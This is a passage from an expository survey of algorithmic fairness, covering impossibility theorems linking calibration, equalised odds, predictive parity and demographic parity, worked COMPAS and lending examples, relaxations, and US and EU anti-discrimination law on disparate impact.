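*An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds* (Stewart, Eva and colleagues, 2024) examines whether replacing calibration with a weaker condition, base rate tracking, avoids the conflict. Base rate tracking requires only that the difference between a group's average score and its base rate be the same in every group. Any difference between two groups' average scores must therefore equal the difference between their base rates.

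Calibration implies base rate tracking, because it makes the difference between the average score and the base rate zero in every group, but the reverse is not true. Suppose there are two groups of three people. In the first group, two people have a positive outcome and all three have a score of 5/6. In the second, one person has a positive outcome and all three have a score of 1/2. The average score exceeds the base rate by 1/6 in both groups, so base rate tracking holds, but neither group's scores are calibrated.

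The relaxation does not help. With x and y defined as before, the difference between a group's average score and its base rate is

p × y + (1 − p) × x − p = x − p × (x + 1 − y).

When x and y are the same in both groups, the difference can be the same in both only if the base rates are equal or x + 1 − y is zero. Neither x nor 1 − y can be negative, so a zero sum again means x = 0 and y = 1, which is perfect prediction. The proof does not require each score to equal the probability it appears to represent, so it also covers scores that are uniformly too high or too low.

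Stewart and colleagues state the same conclusion for a version that requires the ratio of average score to base rate to be the same in every group. That claim is slightly too strong. The ratio equals y + x × (1 − p)/p, so different base rates force x to be 0 but do not restrict y. A score of 0 for everyone with a negative outcome and 0.5 for everyone with a positive one meets the ratio condition and both balance conditions, whatever the base rates. As with Chouldechova's identity, the extra exception is a predictor with no false positives.

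Sufficiency is also weaker than calibration within groups, and it can apply to ranks such as the COMPAS scores. Matsui Smola and Smola prove that when base rates differ, sufficiency and separation can both hold only if everyone with a given score has the same outcome. The scores need not be 0 and 1. Both conditions would hold if every reoffender scored 9 and everyone else scored 4.

Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, propose a much weaker condition, "spanning", which is compatible with separation, and so with equal error rates, even when base rates differ. It requires each group's base rate to lie between the lowest and highest scores in that group. If a group's base rate is 25 per cent and everyone in it scores above 0.25, the scores overstate the group's risk and violate spanning. But spanning rules out little, since giving one person in each group a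 score of 0 and another a score of 1 satisfies it. Nielsen and Stewart acknowledge this, and propose spanning as one requirement among several.

### When a calibrated score fails predictive parity

Chouldechova's result concerns predictions made by applying a threshold to a score, while Kleinberg and colleagues' result concerns the score itself, and neither is a special case of the other. Kleinberg and colleagues' result can still cover yes-or-no predictions if each person's score is the rate of positive outcomes among people with the same prediction. Calibration then requires this rate to be equal across groups, both among the people the predictor flags and among those it does not. Chouldechova needs only the first of these conditions, equal PPV, to derive the same conflict.

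The balance conditions also differ from equal error rates at a threshold, although authors have called both equalised odds. In an example from Nielsen and Stewart, one group has two people with a positive outcome, who score 1/3 and 2/3, and the other group has one, who scores 1/2. The average is the same in both groups, but at a threshold of 0.4 the FNR is 50 per cent in the first group and zero in the second. Separation implies both balance and equal error rates, because it requires the groups to have the same distribution of scores for each outcome.

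A calibrated score can likewise fail predictive parity, because the scores above the threshold may be distributed differently in each group. Chouldechova overlooked this in the 2016 draft of her paper and corrected it in the 2017 version. In the following example, the score is calibrated in two groups of 500 defendants, and the predictor flags everyone with a score above 0.5.

| Score | Group 1: people | Group 1: reoffend | Group 2: people | Group 2: reoffend |
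|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100 | 90 | 20 | 18 |
| 0.6 | 100 | 60 | 180 | 108 |
| 0.2 | 300 | 60 | 300 | 60 |

The predictor flags 200 people in each group. In Group 1, 150 of them reoffend, so the PPV is 0.75. In Group 2, 126 do, so the PPV is 0.63. The FPRs also differ, at 0.17 in Group 1 and 0.24 in Group 2. A calibrated score can therefore fail both predictive parity and equalised odds at the same threshold. Group 2 has the higher FPR despite its lower base rate (37 per cent, against 42 per cent in Group 1). The familiar pattern, in which the group with the higher base rate has the higher FPR, depends on the PPVs and FNRs being close to equal.

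Changing the thresholds can equalise the PPVs, but the result may look perverse. Lowering the PPV in Group 1 to 0.63 would require flagging about 56 of the 300 people in that group with a score of 0.2, while flagging nobody with that score in Group 2. *From Soft Classifiers to Hard Decisions* (2018) calls such threshold adjustments potentially unsatisfying "from a social justice standpoint". It also proves that thresholds cannot in general equalise both the PPV and the share of negative predictions that are correct, even if each group has its own threshold.

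Benger and Ligett show how large the difference can be, using FICO credit scores that are calibrated for Black and white borrowers. The most accurate predictor of who would repay had a PPV of 0.91 for white borrowers and 0.79 for Black borrowers. Making positive and negative predictions equally reliable across the groups reduced accuracy from 88.2 to 86.8 per cent and required deciding some white borrowers' applications at random.

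### Recorded outcomes and fixed base rates

In both theorems, the base rate is the rate of whatever outcome the data record, which for COMPAS is rearrest. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that American police solved 46 per cent of violent crimes and 19.4 per cent of property crimes in 2015, so some defendants with no new arrest probably did reoffend. If unequal policing accounts for the whole difference in base rates, the true rates of reoffending are equal and the criteria need not conflict. Fogliato and colleagues calculated that COMPAS's error rates would be unequal even then.

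The theorems do not determine which criterion to give up. Kleinberg and colleagues explicitly make no recommendation, and Chouldechova describes fairness as a social and ethical concept rather than a statistical one. When base rates differ, however, the theorems do rule out the common argument that unequal error rates in an imperfect risk score show its designers were careless. Any calibrated but imperfect score would then have some imbalance of this kind.

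The theorems also treat base rates as fixed, although people may change their behaviour in response to how an institution classifies them. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (Penn and Patty, 2026) shows that an institution could use this response to satisfy equalised odds and predictive parity together. It would equalise the error rates by randomised post-processing, then adjust the penalties or rewards until both groups behaved alike.

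Suppose a tax authority fines everyone its predictor flags, and the predictor flags 80 per cent of evaders and 20 per cent of honest taxpayers in each of two groups. Evading tax raises a person's chance of a fine by 60 percentage points, so if the fine is $1,000, evaders pay $600 more in fines on average than honest taxpayers. If one group has more to gain from evasion, a larger share of its members will evade when both groups face the same fine. A larger fine for that group could lower its evasion rate to the other group's, which would make the PPVs equal as well as the error rates.

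The drawback is that two people with the same classification pay different fines because they belong to different groups. Penn and Patty compare this to fines that rise with income and to means-tested benefits, which also attach different consequences to the same decision. They do not advocate the scheme. They find that an institution can sometimes satisfy both statistical criteria with the same penalties for everyone, but not in general.

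## How far calibration and equal error rates can be combined

The impossibility results concern exact equality, but few people insist on that, and r-relaxed equalised odds already lets error rates differ by a stated amount. How small the violations of exact equality can be depends mainly on how far apart the base rates are, how accurate the predictor is, and whether the error rates are measured on scores or decisions.

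### What near-equality requires of a score

Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version of their theorem, which allows each of the three conditions a relative error of up to ε. For example, the average score among people with a negative outcome in one group must be within a factor of 1 ± ε of the average in the other. They showed that, for some function f that shrinks to 0 as ε does, either the base rates differ by at most f(ε), or people with a positive outcome have an average score of at least 1 − f(ε) in both groups, which is nearly perfect prediction when ε is small.

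The theorem's statement does not say how quickly f shrinks, so it does not show whether a tolerance of 0.05 is strict or generous. A simpler case is easy to calculate. Suppose a score is exactly calibrated in two groups whose base rates differ by d, and the groups' average scores may differ by up to ε (at most d) for each outcome. Calibration links the average score x among people with a negative outcome to the average y among people with a positive one, through x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y). Solving this for both groups together gives two limits for a group with base rate p:

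x ≤ p × ε/d

1 − y ≤ (1 − p) × ε/d.

A score that gives everyone their group's base rate p has x = p and 1 − y = 1 − p, so the ratio ε/d is the largest share of this uninformative score's error that can remain. With base rates of 50 and 20 per cent and a tolerance ε of 0.05, the ratio is one-sixth, so people with a positive outcome must have average scores of at least 0.92 in the first group and 0.87 in the second. With base rates of 50 and 45 per cent and the same tolerance, the ratio is 1, and even the uninformative score meets the tolerance.

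COMPAS is far from accurate enough to combine calibration with nearly equal error rates. The two groups' base rates differ by 12 percentage points, so with a tolerance of 0.05, its error could be at most about 40 per cent of an uninformative score's. If each defendant's score is the rearrest rate for people of the same race and risk label in ProPublica's counts, its error is more than 90 per cent of an uninformative score's in both groups.

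### Calibration with one equal error rate

Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017) showed in *On Fairness and Calibration* that calibration can be combined with one equal error rate. They use generalised error rates, which apply to scores. The generalised FPR is the average score among people with a negative outcome (x above), and the generalised FNR is the average shortfall from 1 among people with a positive outcome (1 − y). For yes-or-no predictions, these are the ordinary rates.

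On a plot of generalised FNR against generalised FPR, all calibrated scores for a group with base rate p lie on a straight line from (0, 0), which is perfect prediction, to (p, 1 − p), where everyone's score is p. Lines for different base rates meet only at (0, 0), so imperfect calibrated scores for two groups with different base rates can have the same generalised FNR or the same generalised FPR, but not both.

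To match one error rate, in this example the FNR, Pleiss and colleagues make the score worse for the group with the lower rate. They pick a random share α of that group and replace the score of each person picked with the group's base rate. The new score is still calibrated, because people picked at random have positive outcomes at the base rate on average.

| | Generalised FPR | Generalised FNR |
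|---|---|---|
| Group 1 (base rate 50%) | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Group 2 (base rate 20%) | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Group 1 with half its scores replaced | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Replacing every score in Group 1 would raise its FNR to 0.50, so α = (0.40 − 0.30)/(0.50 − 0.30) = 0.5. The FNRs are now equal, but the gap in FPR has grown from 0.20 to 0.30. Equalising the FPRs instead would be impossible, because Group 2 would need a generalised FPR of 0.30, and no calibrated score for that group can have one above its base rate of 0.20.

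If the original scores were the best available, no other calibrated method that meets the same target can reduce the extra errors that randomisation introduces, though it might distribute them less arbitrarily. Each group's generalised error rates lie on a line, so fixing one rate fixes the other. Every calibrated score that meets the target therefore has the same pair of rates as the randomised one. Pleiss and colleagues call their finding unsettling because, for people chosen at random, the method withholds information that the decision maker already has.

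The same result covers any weighted sum of the two error rates. A calibrated score can equalise one such sum across groups, but equalising two different sums again requires perfect prediction. Pleiss and colleagues also give an explicit bound for approximate equality, but warn that it is not tight. No rate can exceed 1, yet for base rates of 50 and 20 per cent and a tolerance of 0.05, their bound on the generalised error rates is about 205, whereas the limits calculated above are at most 0.13.

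### Results on income, heart disease and COMPAS

Pleiss and colleagues tried the method on three datasets, choosing a constraint to suit each.

| Dataset | Groups | What they equalised | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income over $50,000) | Women and men | FNR | Possible, but the FPR gap and overall error grew |
| Heart disease (906 adults) | Middle-aged people and seniors | FPR plus three times FNR | Possible with little change, because the groups were almost equal already |
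| COMPAS | Black and white defendants | FPR | Impossible |

ProPublica's counts show why COMPAS fails. With the scores used above, Black defendants who were not rearrested have an average score of 0.48. Among white defendants who were not rearrested, a calibrated score can average at most 0.39, the base rate for white defendants, so it cannot match the Black average. Equalising the FNR also fails, because it is 0.55 for white defendants and cannot exceed 0.49 for Black defendants.

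Pleiss and colleagues conclude that calibration is incompatible with any error-rate constraint in this case. That is too strong, because the unweighted sum of the false-positive and false-negative rates is already almost equal, at 0.92 for Black defendants and 0.91 for white defendants. But this near-equality has little value here, since one group has more of its error in false positives and the other in false negatives.

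They suggest that the most useful remedy would be better data or features for the group with the higher cost. Noriega-Campero, Bakker and colleagues (2018), in *Active Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, turned this into a method in which the decision maker collects more facts about people in the group that is harder to classify and fewer about people in the other. They tested it on the Adult dataset and on a survey of 70,305 Mexican households, predicting poverty in the latter from up to 183 features. The method achieved calibration and one equal error rate without randomising. For the same average number of features per person, both groups also had lower error rates than under random withholding.

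That advantage depends on information being costly to collect. If the decision maker already has every feature for everyone, using fewer of them for one group is just another way of withholding information.

### Equal error rates at one threshold

Reich and Vijaykumar (2021), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, avoid the conflict by requiring calibration for the score and equal error rates for the decisions made by applying a threshold to it.

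The earlier lending example shows how calibrated scores can produce decisions that satisfy equalised odds. The base rates are 50 and 20 per cent, and both groups have a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.2. Each applicant can be given a score equal to the repayment rate among applicants in their group who received the same decision. In the first group, approved applicants then score 0.80 and rejected ones 0.20. In the second, they score 0.50 and 0.06. These scores are calibrated, and a shared threshold of 0.4 reproduces the original decisions, which satisfy equalised odds.

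Reich and Vijaykumar proved that a calibrated score can produce a given set of decisions at a threshold t if and only if two conditions hold in every group:

- The PPV is at least t.
- Among people not flagged, the share with a positive outcome is below t.

When the groups have the same FPR and TPR, the first condition is hardest to meet in the group with the lower base rate, p_L, and the second in the group with the higher one, p_H. The conditions become

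TPR/FPR ≥ t/(1 − t) × (1 − p_L)/p_L

(1 − FPR)/(1 − TPR) > (1 − t)/t × p_H/(1 − p_H).

The model must also be able to reach the shared pair of rates in both groups. In the lending example with t = 0.4, it can do so if both ROC curves pass above the point where the FPR is 0.17 and the TPR is 0.44, which is not demanding. If t is higher than both base rates, approving nobody meets the conditions, and if t is lower than both, approving everybody does. A solution therefore always exists in those cases, but it may be useless.

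None of this contradicts the theorem for scores. Among applicants who would default, the average score in the example is 0.32 in the first group and 0.15 in the second, so balance still fails. The PPVs also remain 0.80 and 0.50. The error rates are equal only over a limited range of thresholds. A second lender with a threshold of 0.6 would approve people from the first group only. Reich and Vijaykumar can keep the error rates equal across a chosen interval of thresholds, but this requires stricter conditions and makes the score less accurate.

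The method first finds the pair of error rates with the lowest loss that meets the conditions. For each group, a linear program then moves people between score levels, changing the scores as little as possible while keeping them calibrated. Some of these moves are random, so two people with the same original score can end up on opposite sides of the threshold.

Reich and Vijaykumar's method succeeded on the same COMPAS data on which Pleiss and colleagues' method had failed. It produced calibrated scores for 6,150 Black and white defendants, with equal error rates at the threshold ProPublica used. Equal error rates at one threshold are a much weaker requirement than the equal average scores that Pleiss and colleagues sought.

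They also used an American household survey to measure the cost to a hypothetical lender. The model predicted whether people would pay their rent, mortgage and utility bills throughout 2016, and the lender approved anyone with a score above about 0.91. In this test they equalised only the TPR between people with more than a high-school education and people without.

| Score | Lender's loss | TPR (more, less educated) | FPR (more, less educated) | Mean squared error |
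|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate | 0.517 | 0.795, 0.661 | 0.341, 0.255 | 0.072 |
| Calibrated, with equal TPRs | 0.532 | 0.727, 0.727 | 0.299, 0.339 | 0.073 |
| Most accurate without sensitive features | 0.591 | 0.603, 0.518 | 0.202, 0.230 | 0.077 |

Equalising the true positive rates raised the loss by about 3 per cent, and also requiring calibration did not raise it further. Leaving out sensitive features, a common precaution, was worse for the lender and for creditworthy applicants in both groups.

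### How much slack makes three criteria compatible

Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2022), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, argue that the impossibility results matter less in practice than people think, because practitioners usually accept approximate equality. They counted the combinations of FPR, FNR and PPV, in steps of one percentage point, that two groups could have if each measure could differ between them by at most 0, 0.02, 0.05 or 0.10. The count rose from 3,640 at a tolerance of 0 to 199,314 at 0.10. At 0.05, many combinations remained when the base rates differed by less than 20 percentage points.

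Combinations were most common when both base rates were near 50 per cent. Chouldechova's identity explains this because it depends on the odds, p/(1 − p), rather than on the base rate p itself. The odds differ by a factor of 1.5 between base rates of 40 and 50 per cent, but by a factor of 2.25 between 10 and 20 per cent.

These counts show what is arithmetically possible, but not whether a model can achieve it. Bell and colleagues therefore used five real datasets: Ukrainian school-leaving exams, Portuguese school results, Taiwanese loans, diabetes in Bangladesh and American census surveys. Instead of a fixed tolerance, they required each group's FPR, FNR and PPV to be between 0.8 and 1.2 times those of a reference group. For each selection size, they used an optimisation program to search for a set of people that met all three limits, with a PPV of at most 70 per cent.

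The program found such a set for at least one selection size in 29 of 32 combinations of task and protected attribute, and for every size tried in 15 of them. These six cases show the range of results.

| Task | Groups | Base rates | Share of people selected when all three limits held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | Race (four groups) | 42% to 50% | Any |
| Travel time | Race (four groups) | 49% to 69% | 5% to 55% |
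| Diabetes | Women, men | 90%, 45% | 5% to 10% |
| Ukrainian exam | Girls, boys | 4%, 11% | None |
| German exam | Rural, urban | 27%, 9% | None |
| Loan default | Education (three groups) | 11% to 25% | None |

Dividing people by race and sex together, instead of by race alone, had mixed effects on the five census tasks. For predicting income, it widened the largest difference in base rates from 20 to 30 percentage points and lowered the largest workable selection from 50 to 35 per cent. For travel time, it raised the largest workable selection from 55 to 80 per cent. For public medical coverage, it removed the 60 per cent limit, so a selection of any size was workable. The range of workable selection sizes did not change for the other two tasks.

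This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the program was given everyone's outcome before selecting people. It shows that a suitable set of people exists, but doesn't show that a model could find them from their features. Bell and colleagues leave open how to find such a model.

The ratio test is also lenient when few people are selected, which helps to explain the diabetes result. Suppose two groups of 1,000 have base rates of 50 and 20 per cent. A predictor selects 15 people with a positive outcome and 5 with a negative one from the first group, and 24 and 8 from the second. The PPV is 0.75 and the FPR 0.01 in both groups. The FNRs are 0.97 and 0.88, a ratio of 0.91, so all three limits hold. But the TPRs are 3 and 12 per cent, a max-norm violation of 0.09, so people with a positive outcome are four times as likely to be selected if they are in the second group. If selection brings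 a benefit such as treatment, most people in the first group would consider this unequal.

### An accounting identity

Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, give an exact equation for the violations that remain when none of the criteria holds exactly. It requires only global calibration, which means that the score matches the rate of positive outcomes in the population as a whole, though not necessarily in each group. The equation is

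weighted miscalibration + weighted imbalance = mean squared error × difference in group share.

Miscalibration at a given score is the difference between the groups' rates of positive outcomes among people with that score. Imbalance for a given outcome is the difference between the groups' average scores among people with that outcome. Each term is weighted by how many people it covers and how evenly they are divided between the groups. The last factor is the first group's share of people with a positive outcome minus its share of people with a negative outcome.

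The proof splits the covariance between outcome and group once by score and once by outcome, then compares the results. If miscalibration and imbalance are both zero, the comparison shows that either the squared error is zero or the base rates are equal, which is Kleinberg and colleagues' exact theorem.

In this example, two groups of 1,000 people have base rates of 50 and 20 per cent. The first group makes up 500 of the 700 people with a positive outcome (71 per cent) and 500 of the 1,300 with a negative one (38 per cent), so its share differs by 0.33 between the two outcomes. The table shows the total for two levels of error, and what that total means if all of it falls on one side.

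| Mean squared error | Total | Average gap in scores, if calibrated within groups | Average gap in outcomes at the same score, if balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.049 | 0.22 | At least 0.20 |
| 0.10 | 0.033 | 0.15 | At least 0.13 |

The totals look small only because the weights are small. With an error of 0.15 and a score that is calibrated within groups, people with the same outcome must still get scores that differ between groups by 0.22 on average.

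A version for yes-or-no predictions replaces miscalibration with gaps in PPV and in the share of positives among people not flagged. The lending predictor has a mean squared error of 0.15 if each applicant's score is the overall repayment rate among applicants who received the same decision. Its error rates are equal, so the total of about 0.05 comes entirely from differences in predictive value, which are 0.30 among approved applicants and 0.14 among rejected ones.

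### Experiments with the identity

Elzayn and Goldin tested the identity on COMPAS, Adult, German Credit and a Portuguese bank's marketing data. They trained four kinds of model on increasing numbers of features and recalibrated each one. The measured totals closely followed the equation and fell as accuracy improved. Since the identity is a theorem, this mainly confirms that ordinary sample sizes are enough to estimate its terms well.

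A second experiment applied fairness methods from Fairlearn and AIF360. Methods that reduced one kind of violation tended to increase the other. They also tended to reduce accuracy, which made the total larger. Elzayn and Goldin then trained logistic regressions with a penalty on imbalance, and found that a heavier penalty reduced imbalance but increased miscalibration and the total. When they penalised imbalance only among people with a positive outcome, imbalance among people with a negative outcome also fell on some datasets, but on COMPAS it changed sign and grew in the other direction.

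The strict link with squared error holds only for yes-or-no outcomes. Elzayn and Goldin give an example in which the outcome is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the model's inputs reveal only whether it is above one half. The score is 0.75 for people above and 0.25 for people below. One group makes up 90 per cent of the people above and 10 per cent of those below, but within each half, group is unrelated to outcome. The score is calibrated and balanced, although it is imperfect and the groups' average outcomes differ.

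### Why a small total can hide large gaps

Elzayn and Goldin take the identity to show that accuracy and fairness are complements, because a more accurate score has a smaller total. But each term's sign depends on which group has the higher value, so positive and negative terms can cancel in the total.

Suppose two equal-sized groups both have a base rate of 50 per cent, so the total is zero whatever the score. At first, half the people in each group have a score of 0.6 and half 0.4, and both scores are calibrated. The developer then finds better data for the first group, and its scores become 0.9 and 0.1, which are also calibrated. The mean squared error falls from 0.24 to 0.165. Among people with a positive outcome, the first group's average score is now 0.30 higher than the second's, and among people with a negative outcome it is 0.30 lower. The two gaps have equal weights, so they cancel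 and the total remains zero.

At a threshold of 0.5, the first group has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1, and the second has a TPR of 0.6 and an FPR of 0.4. The max-norm violation has risen from 0 to 0.30 because it ignores the signs of the gaps. Better prediction shrinks the net total, in which gaps of opposite sign cancel, but it can widen the gaps that equalised odds measures. Elzayn and Goldin acknowledge that this cancelling has no ethical significance, and suggest that anyone who cares about the largest gap should minimise it directly, with the identity as a constraint.

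### Whether the optimists and pessimists disagree

The mathematical results are consistent. The papers reach different conclusions partly because they use different tolerances and partly because they equalise different quantities.

COMPAS illustrates both points. If Black defendants had the error rates recorded for white defendants (an FPR of 0.23 and an FNR of 0.48), the PPV would be 0.70 for Black defendants and 0.59 for white defendants. The ratio of the PPVs would be 1.19, so the predictor would pass Bell and colleagues' ratio test on all three measures. It would fail a limit of 0.05 on each gap, because the PPVs differ by 0.11. Spreading the gaps evenly across the three measures would just meet that limit. By Chouldechova's identity, Black defendants could have an FPR of 0.28, an FNR of 0.53 and a PPV of 0.64 with the white figures unchanged. However, a score calibrated within groups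 could not come close to meeting the same limit of 0.05 on differences in average scores, as calculated at the start.

Pleiss and colleagues suggest that it may be best to choose either calibration or equal error rates, while Bell and colleagues encourage developers to pursue several criteria at once. Choosing one suits a judge who weighs each probability case by case, because any difference in scores can then affect the decision. Pursuing several is more realistic when an institution applies one fixed threshold, the groups have similar base rates, and the institution can tolerate gaps of several percentage points.

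## Conflicts with demographic parity, a single threshold and individual fairness

Equalised odds conflicts with criteria besides calibration and predictive parity. Many people also expect a fair predictor to select the same share of each group, apply the same threshold to everyone and treat similar people alike. Equal error rates usually rule out the first two, and the usual way of equalising error rates violates the third.

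### Equal error rates and equal selection rates

A group's selection rate is the share of its members who receive a positive prediction. It depends on the base rate p and the two rates in equalised odds:

selection rate = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR.

If groups a and b have the same TPR and FPR, subtracting one group's equation from the other's gives

difference in selection rates = (p_a − p_b) × (TPR − FPR).

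Demographic parity requires this difference to be zero. When the base rates differ, it is zero only if TPR = FPR. The predictor then flags people with positive and negative outcomes equally often, so its predictions carry no information about the outcome. In the earlier lending example, the base rates were 50 and 20 per cent, the TPR was 0.8 and the FPR was 0.2. The approval rates are therefore 50 and 32 per cent, a difference of 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18.

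*Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) gives this known result a useful geometric form. For a fixed selection rate q, a group's possible pairs of FPR and TPR form a straight line on the ROC plot with slope −(1 − p)/p, where p is the group's base rate. Groups with different base rates therefore have lines with different slopes, and these lines cross only at (q, q), on the diagonal, where predictions are no better than chance.

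Their example is a bank that preselects mortgage applications. Among the applicants, a third of the 6,000 experienced workers repay on time, compared with a tenth of the 2,000 young workers. The table shows four possible predictors, with the figure for experienced workers first in each cell.

| Predictor | Selection rate | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30%, 30% | 0.30, 0.30 | 0.30, 0.30 |
| B | 43%, 34% | 0.70, 0.70 | 0.30, 0.30 |
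| C | 30%, 30% | 0.70, 0.70 | 0.10, 0.26 |
| D | 35%, 35% | 0.45, 0.80 | 0.30, 0.30 |

A satisfies both demographic parity and equalised odds, but only because it works like a lottery. B satisfies only equalised odds. C and D satisfy demographic parity and equalise one of the two error rates. Under C, young workers who would not repay are 2.6 times as likely to pass the preselection as experienced workers who would not.

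Approximate versions of the two criteria can coexist, especially if the predictor is weak. Matsui Smola and Smola prove that, in each group,

TPR − FPR ≤ (gap in selection rates + max-norm violation) / (difference in base rates).

With base rates of 50 and 20 per cent and a limit of 0.05 on each gap, the TPR can exceed the FPR by at most 0.33. The lending predictor, with a difference of 0.60, is too accurate to meet both limits.

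COMPAS is much less accurate, so the conflict hardly affects it. Its TPR exceeds its FPR by less than 0.30 in both groups, and the base rates differ by 12 percentage points, so the two gaps need to add up to only about 0.035. The gap in selection rates is 24 points. By ProPublica's counts, the difference in base rates explains about 3.5 of those points, and the differences in TPR and FPR explain about 10 each. Equalising COMPAS's error rates would therefore bring it much closer to demographic parity.

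A developer can trade accuracy for parity by taking a predictor with equal error rates and giving a random share of people the same decision. If the lender rejects a random half of all applicants, the gap in approval rates falls from 18 points to 9, while the TPR falls to 0.4 and the FPR to 0.1. No predictor with equal error rates and a 9-point gap can have a larger difference between its TPR and FPR.

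Transforming the data before training does not avoid the problem. Some methods try to remove all information about group from the features, so that any model trained on them will be fair. Matsui Smola and Smola show that if base rates differ and the transformed features satisfy both independence and separation, the features contain no information about the outcome.

### Audits that compare selection rates

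Several audit rules are based only on selection rates. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use automated hiring tools to commission an independent audit each year and publish a summary. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by that of the most-selected group. The city sets no minimum ratio and does not ask for error rates. The older four-fifths rule, from American federal guidelines of 1978, generally treats a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact.

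In the mortgage example, C passes the four-fifths rule because its selection rates are equal, even though its FPRs differ by 16 percentage points. B has equal error rates but fails the rule because its selection-rate ratio is 0.78.

Selection rates are popular partly because calculating them requires no data on outcomes, and an employer never learns how rejected candidates would have performed. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights takes a similar approach in its framework for assessing risk profiling, which compares each group's share of the people selected with its share of the population. Bargh and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to testing for demographic parity, and note that the framework does not explicitly mention false positive or false negative rates.

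They recommend checking whether base rates differ before relying on such a comparison. This is sensible but often difficult, because estimating base rates requires outcomes that the auditor lacks. The auditor could obtain these outcomes by investigating a random sample of people.

Equal selection rates can also hide differences in how a model reaches its decisions for each group. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* explains that a model may favour a group on one feature and penalise it on another, so that the effects cancel. The thesis proposes training a second model to predict people's group from explanations of the first model's decisions. If the predictions are better than chance, the explanations differ by group. Equal error rates can hide the same cancellation among people with the same outcome.

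### One threshold for everyone

A single threshold rarely equalises error rates, because it usually puts the groups at different points on the ROC plot. ProPublica tried two thresholds for COMPAS, counting scores above 4 or scores above 7 as positive. Lowering the FPR for Black defendants to the 23 per cent that white defendants have at the lower threshold would require a threshold between the two. Some middle scores would then count as "higher risk" for a white defendant and "low risk" for a Black one.

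Reich and Vijaykumar's method achieves equal error rates at a shared threshold, but it first adjusts each group's scores separately, so it still uses group membership.

Matsui Smola and Smola measured which group loses when error rates are equalised. On the Adult income data, the largest difference between TPR and FPR that any threshold could achieve was 0.73 for one sex and 0.63 for the other. With equal error rates, it was 0.63 for both. The same pattern held in all 30 random splits of three datasets. By this measure, equalising error rates makes only the easier-to-predict group worse off.

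### Disparate treatment in American law

American law distinguishes disparate treatment, treating people differently because of a protected attribute, from disparate impact. According to Greenberg Traurig's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Regarding Disparate-Impact Liability*, disparate impact applies when a neutral-looking practice has a statistically significant effect on a protected group. The Supreme Court first recognised it in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), and in 1991 Congress amended Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which covers employment.

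Separate thresholds by race or sex look like disparate treatment, because two people with the same score can receive different decisions solely because of their group. The US Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to "use different cutoff scores" on hiring tests on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Lenders may not discriminate by race, and public bodies face strict constitutional limits on racial classifications.

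The law is less clear about methods that use group membership only in training, such as Agarwal and colleagues' reductions approach. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against New Haven for discarding the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because of their racial pattern. But it also said that employers may consider, before giving a test, how to design it to be fair to people of every race. Training a model under equalised odds and then applying it without regard to race arguably resembles such design, but the case did not concern algorithms, so it does not settle the question.

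### The 2025 executive order and later changes

Disparate-impact law gives institutions a reason to reduce disparities, but the federal government has largely turned against it. Executive Order 14281, which President Trump signed on 23 April 2025, argues that the threat of liability all but requires businesses to "engage in racial balancing" (quoted in Crowell & Moring's *President Trump Issues Executive Order Deprioritizing Disparate Impact Theory of Discrimination*, 2025).

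According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), the order tells agencies to give enforcement low priority and review pending cases. It also tells the Attorney General to repeal or amend the disparate-impact regulations under Title VI, which prohibits racial discrimination in federally funded programmes. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Trump’s Executive Order*, which criticises the order, says the order also pushes agencies to ask courts to lift existing injunctions and consent decrees. The order may also affect state laws, because the Attorney General must determine whether federal authority overrides them, according to the National Association of Realtors' *Executive Order Targets Disparate Impact Liability*.

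Federal agencies went further in 2026:

- **July:** The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) voted 2–1 to propose ending a requirement, in force since 1966, for larger employers to report their workers' sex and race, according to Greene (2026), in *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*. These reports count employees by job category, so they show representation but not error rates.
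- **August:** The Federal Trade Commission renounced disparate-impact cases, arguing that they exceed its authority and effectively force companies to make decisions based on race (Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*).
- **October:** A proposal to withdraw the EEOC's decades-old guidelines on hiring practices went to the White House for review (Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*). The description fits the 1978 guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule.

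An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so disparate-impact claims under Title VII remain possible. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026), Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, argues that the law still covers AI hiring tools and that the test for any such tool is whether it measures what the job requires. A tool could pass that test with unequal error rates.

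The order therefore weakens one incentive to reduce disparities but does not make group thresholds legally safer. It mainly targets decisions that take race into account, as group thresholds openly do.

### What European law allows

EU law makes a similar distinction between direct and indirect discrimination. The Race Equality Directive of 2000 bans treating people less favourably because of their race, with narrow exceptions that include measures to compensate for existing disadvantages. It is uncertain whether group thresholds could qualify as such measures. In employment cases about sex, the EU's Court of Justice rejected automatic priority for women in *Kalanke* (1995). In *Marschall* (1997), it accepted a preference that left room to consider each candidate individually, which a fixed threshold for each group does not allow.

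Using group data to audit or train a model is easier to justify. EU data protection law generally prohibits processing data on racial or ethnic origin unless an exception applies. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, created an exception, subject to safeguards, for developers of high-risk systems who strictly need such data to detect and correct bias. This exception does not by itself permit different decisions for different groups.

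### Similar people and random decisions

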